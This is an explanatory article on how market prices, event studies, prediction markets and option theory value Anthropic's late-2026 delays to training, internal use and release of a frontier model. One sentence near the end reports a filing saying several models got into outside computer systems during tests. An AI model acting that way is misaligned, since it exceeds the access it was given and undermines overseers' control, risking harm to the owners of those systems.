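# How mark-to-market valuation shapes the perceived cost of delaying a frontier AI model

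## Market prices, frontier models and the kinds of delay

Mark-to-market valuation means restating an asset's value at its current market price instead of the price its owner paid. Accounting rules often require banks and investment funds to do this, and private shareholders do it whenever they look at their accounts. Since November 2026 they have been able to do it with shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic is one of a few companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. When such a company holds a model back for safety, traders can reprice its shares within minutes, which gives every shareholder a dollar figure for what the delay seems to have cost. Shareholders have no such figure for averted harm, meaning harm that the delay prevented or made less likely, because it isn't traded on a market.

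### Gains and losses on paper

Suppose someone buys a share at $50 and later sees it quoted at $80. Marked to market, the share is worth $80, and she has an unrealised gain of $30 because she has not sold it. The next day, the company announces bad news and the price drops to $70. She is still $20 ahead of what she paid, but her account shows a $10 loss for the day. No cash has moved since she bought the share. If she had kept it in her records at $50, she would have seen neither the gain nor the fall. Marking to market resets the point of comparison to the latest price, so someone well in profit can feel that the news has cost her money.

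Anthropic sold shares at $83 before its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, when they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the close, investors who had paid $83 had an unrealised gain of $14.17 a share, while those who had bought the same shares at the opening price had an unrealised loss of $14.33 a share.

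Restating values can also cause a company whose business is doing well to report a large loss. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 showed a loss of about $80 billion, despite positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the gap to notes the company had issued, whose value rose with its share value. As Anthropic became more valuable, it had to restate what it owed on them, and the increase was recorded as a loss.

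Accountants use the term fair value for the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale today. If a market quotes a price, they can use that price. Otherwise they have to estimate it, as anyone who held Anthropic shares had to do until November 2026.

### From funding rounds to a quoted price

Outsiders infer a private company's value from whatever sales of its shares take place. The main ones are funding rounds, in which investors negotiate a price for new shares. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, a figure that includes the new cash. The investors bought a little under 7% of the company. The $965 billion comes from applying their price to the other 93% too, which nobody was selling in that round. The official valuation had been $380 billion in February, as Quartz (2026) noted, and it rose to $965 billion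 in a single step.

Share sales by staff also provide market prices. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let employees sell some of their shares. The $350 billion was a "pre-money" figure, which leaves out the cash from the funding round then under way, so it is consistent with the $380 billion. Outside investors would buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former staff with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) reported that the sale had closed by 11 April, still at $350 billion, and that staff had sold less than investors expected. About seven weeks later, the May round valued the company at more than two and a half times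 as much, so the April price was badly out of date even though people had traded at it.

Existing holders can also sell privately to other investors on the secondary market. By July such deals implied a value of $1.2 trillion, though almost nobody was willing to sell, according to Dina's *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026). In early November a contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid gave speculators something closer to a continuous price. The contract, which tracked Anthropic without conferring any ownership, implied $98 a share, or about $1.7 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). Trading in two such contracts totaled about $250 million in 24 hours, which is very little compared with the implied value.

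The listing replaced these scattered valuations with one public price. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the US public, that its shares had never had a public market and that it is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, which for Anthropic is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, had suggested that this status might lead some investors to discount the shares.

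Strong demand let Anthropic sell 980 million shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million at $70 to $78 it had planned, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That valuation is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning it also counts shares people have a right to receive but do not yet own. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the valuation by about $18 billion, although investors bought only about one share in eighteen at the offering.

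About $15 billion of shares changed hands in the first minute of trading, EconoTimes reported, more than double the entire staff share sale planned for the spring. If Anthropic had postponed a model in March 2026, no new price would have appeared until somebody negotiated a deal, and by then the postponement would have been one of dozens of considerations. Now that the company is listed, the market immediately prices in an announcement made during trading hours.

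A price that updates faster is not necessarily a better estimate. On that first morning the shares fell from $111.50 to about $97 in half an hour, and EconoTimes reported no company news behind the fall, only a weak day for technology shares. Professional investors also disagreed about the starting valuation. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told *Newsweek* that it was "too rich for our tastes".

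### Four decisions that news reports call a delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about slowing AI development. He disclosed several delays in it, and the company's shares rose about 16% that day. News reports differed on what he had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) was about training, while CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) was about release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to release in the headline but to training in the text. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the passage in which Amodei distinguishes release from internal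 use, but applied the six-week training delay to both.

The confusion matters here because the decisions postpone different amounts of income, at different times.

**Training delay.** Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to the essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted the time to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale throughout, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out, so the company lost no current income.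 It postponed income from a model that does not exist yet, by about six weeks if every later stage slips equally.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, since Amodei is talking about a lead over rivals and Lifland about the date of a capability, but neither is an estimate of income. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks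 on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would cost it very little.

**Delay of internal use.** Anthropic's staff can use a new model before customers do, and much of that use goes into building the next one. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Amodei disclosed that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. No customer pays for internal use, so delaying it loses no income directly, and any cost comes later, through slower research.

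Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build a successor, Nolan reported. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both figures are medians and very uncertain. By his figures, a two-week wait repeated with every model slows progress more than a single six-week delay to a training run.

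In a **release pause**, the company has finished the model and paid to train it, but customers cannot buy it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The passage Johnson quotes ties the end of the pause to the quality of the classifiers, not to a date.

A release pause immediately postpones income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. But older models continue to bring in revenue during a pause, so the company forgoes only the extra revenue the new model would have added. If the new model would have raised sales by a hypothetical 10%, a six-week pause would hold back about $770 million.

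Some of that money would arrive later and some would go to competitors for good. The time cost of a delay is the value a company loses in these two ways. There is some evidence for the loss to competitors. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI, its main rival. But this is one observer's reading of one quarter, and he also mentions a seasonal dip in usage as a possible reason.

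**Restricted release.** A company can also sell a model only to selected users. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered a model called Claude Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a software security consortium. Members paid five times the price of Opus, a model on general sale, but Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, as Buntz reported. The company therefore receives some income on time, less the subsidy, and postpones what other customers would have paid. The postponed amount depends on how many buyers it turns away, so a restricted release can cost nearly as much as a full pause or hardly anything.

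### Who sees a number

Only the two decisions about release change what customers can buy this quarter, but a share price can respond to all four because investors pay for income they expect years from now. A training delay with no effect on current sales can still move the price on the day the company announces it. Shareholders and funds then record the new price in their accounts, employees use it to value their own shares, and the executives who decided on the delay see it too.

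Nobody sends a corresponding figure to the people whom the delay may have protected. Suppose better misuse classifiers stop a criminal from using a new model to break into a hospital's records. Neither the hospital nor its patients learn of the attempt, and Anthropic can at most count a blocked request. The break-in would have been an external harm, one that falls on people other than the company and its investors, and it would not have appeared in Anthropic's sales even if it had happened.

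When a company delays a model, some people see the effect as a number and others do not, and this difference may affect the decision. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a listing document exists to inform people who may buy the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that despite the filing's length, the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

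## How a share price puts a number on a delay

Shareholders pay in advance for income from models the company has not trained yet, but they pay less for income that comes later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 due in a year is worth about $91 today, and a further six-week delay lowers that to about $90. Delaying a model lowers the present value of its income in the same way, but the sums are much larger.

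The share price already reflects the release date shareholders expect, so a delay moves the price, while a release on that date may not move it at all.

### The formula for time cost

If all the income from the company's next model arrives d years late and nothing else changes, the part of the company's value that depends on that model falls from V to V × e^(−rd), where r is the discount rate and e is about 2.718.

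Rivals add to the loss. If they wear away the next model's advantage at a yearly rate c while the company waits, the two rates add together:

time cost = V(1 − e^(−(r + c)d))

For a delay of a few weeks, V × (r + c) × d gives nearly the same answer, so doubling the delay roughly doubles the cost.

The example below uses a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, giving it a market value of $1.42 trillion, according to a Korean market report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. All the inputs are assumptions, although two match reported figures.

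| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole company | $1.42 trillion | Closing value reported by 정 |
| Part resting on the next model (V) | 25%, or $355 billion | Invented |
| Delay (d) | 6 weeks, or 0.115 years | The minimum that Anthropic announced |
| Discount rate (r) | 10% a year | Invented |
| Erosion by rivals (c) | 0 or 50% a year | Invented |

If rivals take nothing, c is 0 and (r + c)d is 0.10 × 0.115, or 0.0115, so the next model loses about 1.1% of its value, or $4.1 billion. If c is 50%, (r + c)d rises to 0.069 and the loss to 6.7%, or about $24 billion. The closing price implies about 13.3 billion shares, so the delay costs 31 cents a share in the first case and $1.78 in the second. Both are much smaller than the drop of about $14 a share in half an hour on Anthropic's first morning of trading.

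The $1.42 trillion counts only shares that already exist. The fully diluted count used at the listing gives about $1.9 trillion at the same share price, which would make every cost in the example about 35% higher.

### Why the answer depends on rivals

Whether r is 8% or 12% makes little difference over six weeks. The choice of c matters far more. One way to think about c is to ask how long rivals would take to wear away half of the new model's advantage.

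| Time for the advantage to halve | c | Time cost of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $4.1 billion |
| 17 months | 50% | $24 billion |
| 8 months | 100% | $42 billion |
| 3 months | 277% | $100 billion |

No market quotes a value for c, so outsiders have to guess. Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests a high figure. So does Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. On that reading, delaying one model also delays later models, so a larger share of the company's value belongs in V.

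But the bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for most of V. A rival that catches up on quality doesn't win every customer the next day, since many have contracts or have built their software around one supplier. And c depends on what the rivals do. If they delay their own models by the same six weeks, c falls towards zero and only the $4.1 billion remains.

The formula also assumes that a six-week delay moves the whole stream of income back by six weeks, with customers still wanting the model six weeks longer than planned. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, the company loses those six weeks of sales for good. For a model with a steady income and a commercial life of one year, that is six weeks out of 52, or about $41 billion of the $355 billion, which is close to the cost at c = 100%.

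### Why the price may not fall

Time cost is always a loss, so it can't explain a rise such as the one on 30 November. An announcement also gives traders news about other things, and the change in the company's value is roughly:

− (time cost of the delay − time cost that traders already expected)
+ change in value from what the delay reveals
+ (fall in the chance of a disaster × what the company would lose in it)

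According to the first line, an announcement moves the price only to the extent that it surprises traders. Suppose traders had given a 40% chance to exactly this delay, with c at 50%. The price would already be about $9.5 billion lower than if they had ruled the delay out. Announcing the delay would lower the price by the remaining $14 billion, while announcing that training would start on time would raise it by $9.5 billion.

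Announcing a delay can raise the share price if traders had feared a longer one. Under the same assumptions, a ten-week delay costs about $39 billion. If traders expect ten weeks and the company announces six, its value should rise by about $15 billion. Someone who looks only at that day's price would conclude that the delay created value, although the company is still worth $24 billion less than it would be with no delay.

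Anthropic's investors had some warning. EconoTimes reported on the day of the listing that, according to the prospectus, the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This may be the same delay that Amodei described eleven days later, in which case part of his news was already public. But in October Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A shareholder who agreed with him would have found the November announcement more surprising than one who had noticed the passage about weight theft.

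The second line covers what people learn about the model and the management. A company may hold a model back because it works badly, in which case V was too high all along. Or the model may be more powerful than expected, which is worrying for the public but suggests that customers will pay a lot for it. In the example with c at 50%, traders would only have to raise their estimate of V by about 7% to cancel the whole time cost.

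Both kinds of news were circulating on 30 November. Nolan reported Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, along with weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. A trader who believed them had a reason to value the next model more highly, whatever its release date.

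It is hard to say whether other details in the announcement raised or lowered the cost of the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. If traders put a 30% chance on the delay doubling to twelve weeks, the expected time cost at c = 50% rises from $24 billion to about $30 billion. But the same details may also have reassured investors who worry about careless management, which would reduce the cost.

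The third line covers losses the company itself would bear. If somebody stole the weights of Anthropic's next model, they could run it without paying, and competitors might sell something very similar. A serious accident could bring lawsuits or drive customers away. When a delay makes these events less likely, shareholders gain.

In the worst case for shareholders, the company becomes worthless and they lose $1.42 trillion. With no erosion by rivals, the delay costs $4.1 billion, or 0.29% of that loss. The delay therefore covers its cost if it reduces the chance of losing the whole company by about 0.29 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.71%. With c at 50%, the required reduction is about 1.7 percentage points. For an accident that would destroy only a tenth of the company's value, both figures are ten times as large.

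Nobody can measure a reduction of 0.29 percentage points in the risk of a disaster, because no frontier AI company has a long record of disasters from which to calculate the odds. Six weeks of security work might cut the risk by several points or by almost nothing. The break-even figure is still useful in an argument, because anyone who says the delay was bad for shareholders has to believe either that it reduced the risk by less than 0.29 points or that rivals will take a lot of business in six weeks.

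Harm to outsiders enters this calculation only where the company would end up paying for it, through damages or lost sales.

### Where expectations about releases come from

To work out how much of a delay surprised traders, one has to know when they expected the release. One can't read this directly from a share price, because the price combines expectations about every model, computing costs and much else. Investors estimate release dates from company statements, the gaps between earlier releases, and leaks.

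Some also look at prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest, where people trade contracts on a single event. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people often read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Contracts with different deadlines can show how likely each range of dates is. Suppose a contract on a release by the end of March costs 30 cents, one for the end of April 60 cents, and one for the end of May 80 cents. Traders then seem to give a 30% chance to a release by the end of March, 30% to April, 20% to May and 20% to something later. If the prices change after an announcement, the shift in the average date they imply is an estimate of the unexpected part of d.

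Traders were betting on a pause at Anthropic well before Amodei's essay. On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that the company would pause AI training by the end of that month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). These odds suggest that the idea was no longer a complete surprise by late November. They don't show that shareholders then saw a 40% chance of a six-week delay, since the contract had a different deadline and postponing the start of one training run is not obviously the same as pausing training.

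Prediction markets can also stand in for a share price that doesn't exist yet. Before Anthropic's listing, Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the company's value had dropped by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. On one of these markets, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and 6.5% to one between $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

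Whether the traders were right depends on what "valuation" means. If only existing shares are counted, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price and $1.3 trillion at the first day's close, both below the favoured range. The fully diluted figures are about $1.5 trillion and $1.76 trillion. These four values fall in, or on the edge of, four different brackets of the same market, so a reader who didn't check the contract's rules could easily misunderstand what the traders were predicting.

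### How far to trust the odds

Only $319,365 had been traded in that valuation market, for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A bet on the leading range cost 68.3 cents and a bet against it cost 37.3 cents. The two prices add up to more than $1, so nobody could expect to profit from correcting the price if the true chance was between about 63% and 68%. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting informed trading in these markets, warns that the public tends to start trusting them while trading is still thin and single trades can move prices a lot.

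Even in busy markets, a price is not exactly a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared the prices in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with what later happened. The method converts each price p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line relating these to the log-odds of the actual outcomes. If the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero, a price of 40 cents corresponds to a 40% chance. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so likely events are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced.

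On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. Le found that the slope also varied by subject, from 1.09 for cryptocurrency to 1.83 for politics one week to one month before closing. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 39% with the cryptocurrency slope and about 32% with the politics slope, ignoring any shift of the whole line up or down. Le gives no separate figure for technology launches, which are grouped with celebrity events and internet memes, so it is unclear which correction fits a bet on an AI model.

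Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated the return from holding each purchase until the outcome was known. In their technology category, contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost about 20% on average, and those bought for 90 cents or more gained about 0.8%. A 5-cent contract with that average loss would therefore imply a chance of about 4%. Contracts on unlikely events were overpriced, which agrees in direction with Le's result.

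Technology made up only about 1% of the money in their sample, though, and when they weighted purchases by the amount paid, the loss on cheap technology contracts could have been due to chance. Across all subjects, cheap contracts lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally but gained 4.1% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts by event before averaging. A release with a dozen possible dates is one event with many contracts, so it isn't safe to apply a standard correction to each date.

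Another problem with release dates is that some people know them in advance. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays an investigation by *Wired*. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. Thirteen accounts opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's browser bet $309,486 on its launch date, almost as much as had been traded in total on Anthropic's valuation.

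Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended such bets because they give people a reason to reveal what they know. Insider trading does make the price just before a launch more accurate. But ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may stay away, which leaves the market thinner the rest of the time. An accurate price two days before a launch also doesn't help much in valuing a delay, which depends on what people expected weeks or months earlier.

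Errors of this size are tolerable in this example. If the true prior chance of the delay was 32% rather than 40%, the surprise at c = 50% would cost $16 billion instead of $14 billion. The uncertainty about rivals matters much more, because raising c from zero to 50% multiplies the cost by almost six.

### The option to wait

A delay can have value as well as a time cost, according to real options theory, a branch of finance that studies when to make investments that are hard to undo. A company that can act now or later holds something like a stock option. If it waits, it may learn something that changes its decision, and it gives up that chance once it acts.

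Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide whether to release it today. The model has a 90% chance of being sound and worth $430 billion, and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw, in which case releasing it would cost the company $320 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The probability-weighted average is $387 billion minus $32 billion, or $355 billion, the same V as before.

If six weeks of testing would show for certain whether the model has the flaw, the company could release a sound model and drop a flawed one. It would avoid the $32 billion of expected loss and keep the $387 billion of expected gain, six weeks late. With r at 10% and c at 50%, that is worth $361 billion today, $6 billion more than an immediate release. If rivals take nothing during the delay, the difference is about $28 billion.

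The gain from waiting grows with the uncertainty. At c = 50%, if the flaw would cost $640 billion and the average stayed at $355 billion, waiting would be worth $36 billion more than an immediate release. A company therefore has reason to take longer over a model it understands poorly than over a small update.

Rivals weaken the case for waiting, however, because a three-month lead can disappear quickly. In the original example, releasing immediately is better once c is above about 65%. The quality of the tests matters just as much. If they catch the flaw only half the time and the company releases the model whenever it passes, waiting is worth $346 billion at c = 50%, $9 billion less than releasing at once. If managers would release the model whatever the tests found, the option is worth nothing and only the time cost is left.

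The argument also holds only if a release is hard to reverse. A company can take a faulty model off sale, so it might do better to release early and fix problems as they appear. But it can't get stolen weights back, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm already done. Some flaws show up only when many people use a model, so longer private testing would reveal little about them. A restricted release may be a better way to find these flaws, because the company sees real use while fewer people can do damage.

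Anthropic's training delay fits this account only in part. The company kept the option to extend the delay in January, when it would know more about its progress, and Nolan reported no commitment to start by a fixed date. But much of the work during those weeks went into improving security, which reduces the risk even if nobody learns anything new. That benefit belongs in the own-risk line of the earlier calculation. It overlaps with the option value of testing because both include losses that the company avoids. An investor who simply adds the two will count part of the $32 billion twice.

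## What one company's delay did to its share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced it was delaying a model. To anyone marking the shares to market, the delay looked like a gain of about $190 billion. Analysts usually check whether news caused a gain like this with an event study, which estimates the effect of the news by comparing the share's return with the return expected without it.

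### How an event study works

An event study starts from the day investors learned the news, or the next trading day if it came out in the evening. Many studies cover two or three days because news can leak early and traders can be slow to react, but each extra day brings in more unrelated news.

The researcher then works out an expected return from an earlier stretch of trading, called the estimation window, which often covers about 120 trading days. Comparing the share's daily returns in that window with the market's gives a straight line:

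expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market is flat. A share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 should rise 3% when the market rises 2%. If it falls 1% instead, its abnormal return is −4%.

Whether an abnormal return of −4% is remarkable depends on how much the share's abnormal returns usually vary. If they had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in the estimation window, a move that large would happen by chance on about one day in twenty. It would be fairly ordinary if the standard deviation was 4 points.

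Even a very unusual return shows only that something happened, not what caused it. When two pieces of news arrive on the same day, researchers can't use this calculation to separate their effects. They therefore average the returns from many announcements of the same kind, so that unrelated good and bad news largely cancels out.

Suppose a delay lowers a company's value by 5%, and unrelated news moves its share price with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The price would still rise after about a quarter of delay announcements. If the loss were 2%, the price would rise after about 40% of them. But averaging over a hundred announcements would reduce the noise to 0.8 points, and either loss would probably be detectable.

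### What late products have cost other companies

In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal applied this method to 101 announcements that a new product would be late. On average, the companies lost 5.25% of their market value.

Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before its announcement, and the same percentage of that would be $64 billion. This is well above the $24 billion loss from the delay alone in the earlier example, which assumed that rivals erode the new model's advantage at 50% a year. One reason for the gap may be that late products are often in trouble, so investors mark the company down for the trouble as well as the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic chose to delay and that no incident prompted it, so an investor who believed him had less reason to think worse of the model.

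On the other hand, six weeks may matter more in AI than it did in most industries before 1997. The study doesn't establish which effect is larger, but it does show that investors have usually treated delays as bad news, so a 15.9% rise needs explaining.

Hendricks and Singhal later found, in *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* (2008), that delays also hurt profitability. This supports the idea that shareholders were right to mark the companies down, though the study used company accounts and didn't repeat the test on share prices.

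### The price on 30 November

Amodei seems to have published his essay shortly before the New York market opened at 9:30 a.m. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) carries two timestamps, 9:07 and 10:04. The earlier one fits Nolan's account that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening, after the announcement.

The first trade was a little lower than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives an opening price of $96.63, 5.2% above the previous close of $91.88. The shares reached $102.32 by about 1:30 p.m. and closed at $106.45, up $14.57 on the day. Only a third of the gain was in the opening price, although the essay was probably already public by then. Investors may have needed time to digest its more than 4,000 words, but the slow climb could also reflect other news that arrived during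 the day.

To estimate the abnormal return roughly, one can assume that Anthropic would otherwise have matched the 1.45% rise in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies. That leaves 14.4%, or about $177 billion. Other assumptions give quite different answers, as the table shows. The index and Alphabet figures come from 정.

| Assumed return without the news | Expected | Abnormal | In dollars |
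|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the S&P 500 | 0.65% | 15.2% | $186 billion |
| Same as the Nasdaq | 1.45% | 14.4% | $177 billion |
| Same as the Philadelphia chip index | 2.74% | 13.1% | $161 billion |
| Three times the Nasdaq | 4.35% | 11.5% | $141 billion |
| 4.75 times the Nasdaq | 6.9% | 9.0% | $110 billion |
| Same as Alphabet | 7.4% | 8.5% | $104 billion |

The multiple of 4.75 comes from the previous session, Friday 27 November, when Anthropic gained 10.98% and the Nasdaq 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). One day is far too little data to estimate a β, so this row is only an illustration. Still, a high β would not be surprising. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the company as a widely used proxy for betting on AI in general, and such a share would tend to swing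 more than the market.

β can't be estimated properly here because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five daily returns instead of the usual 120 or so. With five returns, an abnormal return has to exceed about 3.2 standard deviations to pass the conventional test for ruling out chance, compared with about 2 for a normal estimation window. If the standard deviation was 5 points, a return of 14.4% is 2.9 standard deviations, which fails the test here but would pass easily with six months of trading data.

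The 5-point figure may be too low. Friday's abnormal return against the Nasdaq was 8.7%, and EconoTimes did not attribute it to company news. Earlier that week the shares had touched $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), which was 24% below their first-day close.

These swings may have been partly due to how few of the shares were publicly held. Anthropic eventually sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), about 8.5% of all its shares. On 30 November, investors traded 335.5 million shares, 2.3 times as many as on the previous Friday. Their trades set the price that every other holder then used to value a stake.

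### Whether the delay was news

Investors probably first learned of the training delay before 30 November. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported the same day that the prospectus had a passage about a delay to pretraining. The two accounts are very similar.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
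|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pretraining of a new frontier model | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | None | From November to January |
| Reason | Protecting the weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |

Radar Digital noted that Anthropic had not identified the model or said when the delay occurred. Anthropic wrote about the delay in the past tense in October, before a training run planned for November could have been late. It may have been describing an earlier delay to another model. More likely, it had already decided to postpone the November run and disclosed the decision because it was about to sell shares. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the decision was recent, which is consistent with a decision in October.

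If it was the same delay, the right event day is 26 October, when Anthropic had no quoted share price. Investors then had more than three weeks to read the passage before the listing, and they still paid more than the company had planned to ask. They could also read in the filing that Anthropic had interrupted some of its riskier training environments after several models got into outside computer systems during tests. Anyone who read the filing closely should not have been shocked that the company would delay training for safety.

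Investors would then have learned fairly little that was new about the training delay itself. If they had taken "more than a month" to mean 31 days and now learned that it was 42, the extra 11 days would cost about $6.4 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value, assuming the same 50% erosion as before. If the whole delay was news, the cost would be $24 billion, or 2%. Either effect would be hard to see in a share price that had moved 11% on the previous trading day.

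The essay contained other news, including the release pause, the delay of internal use and the transfers of staff to safety work. The release pause could affect income soonest, but Amodei gave no figure for it.

These details may also have changed what investors thought of management. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic was playing down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor who shared that view learned on 30 November that the company had made several. Whether this made the shares more attractive depends on whether the investor wanted the company to make such sacrifices.

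### Did investors reward caution?

According to 정, one popular explanation for the rise was that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. This makes some sense. A business that gives Anthropic its confidential data may prefer a supplier that takes theft seriously, and shareholders also gain from a lower risk of disaster.

But shares in Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google builds the rival Gemini models, rose 7.4%. They should not have risen that much if investors were rewarding Anthropic's caution. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so some of its gain may reflect the rise in Anthropic's price, but that can't be the main reason. A hypothetical one-tenth stake in Anthropic would have gained $19 billion. That would explain a 7.4% rise only in a company worth about $257 billion, and Alphabet is worth many times that.

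Anthropic's shares rose twice as much as Alphabet's. News that was good for both companies, such as higher expectations of what AI models can earn, could explain both rises. Traders may also have expected Google to win customers while Anthropic waited, but that fits the price moves less well because it would have been bad for Anthropic.

One possible explanation is the news about cryptography. On 30 November, four papers appeared online about lattices, mathematical structures that several encryption schemes use to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said one of its internal Claude research models had discovered the results. The internet security company Cloudflare said the work was theoretical and didn't affect any system in use. Even so, an investor could take it as a sign that Anthropic had a more capable model than its rivals knew about.

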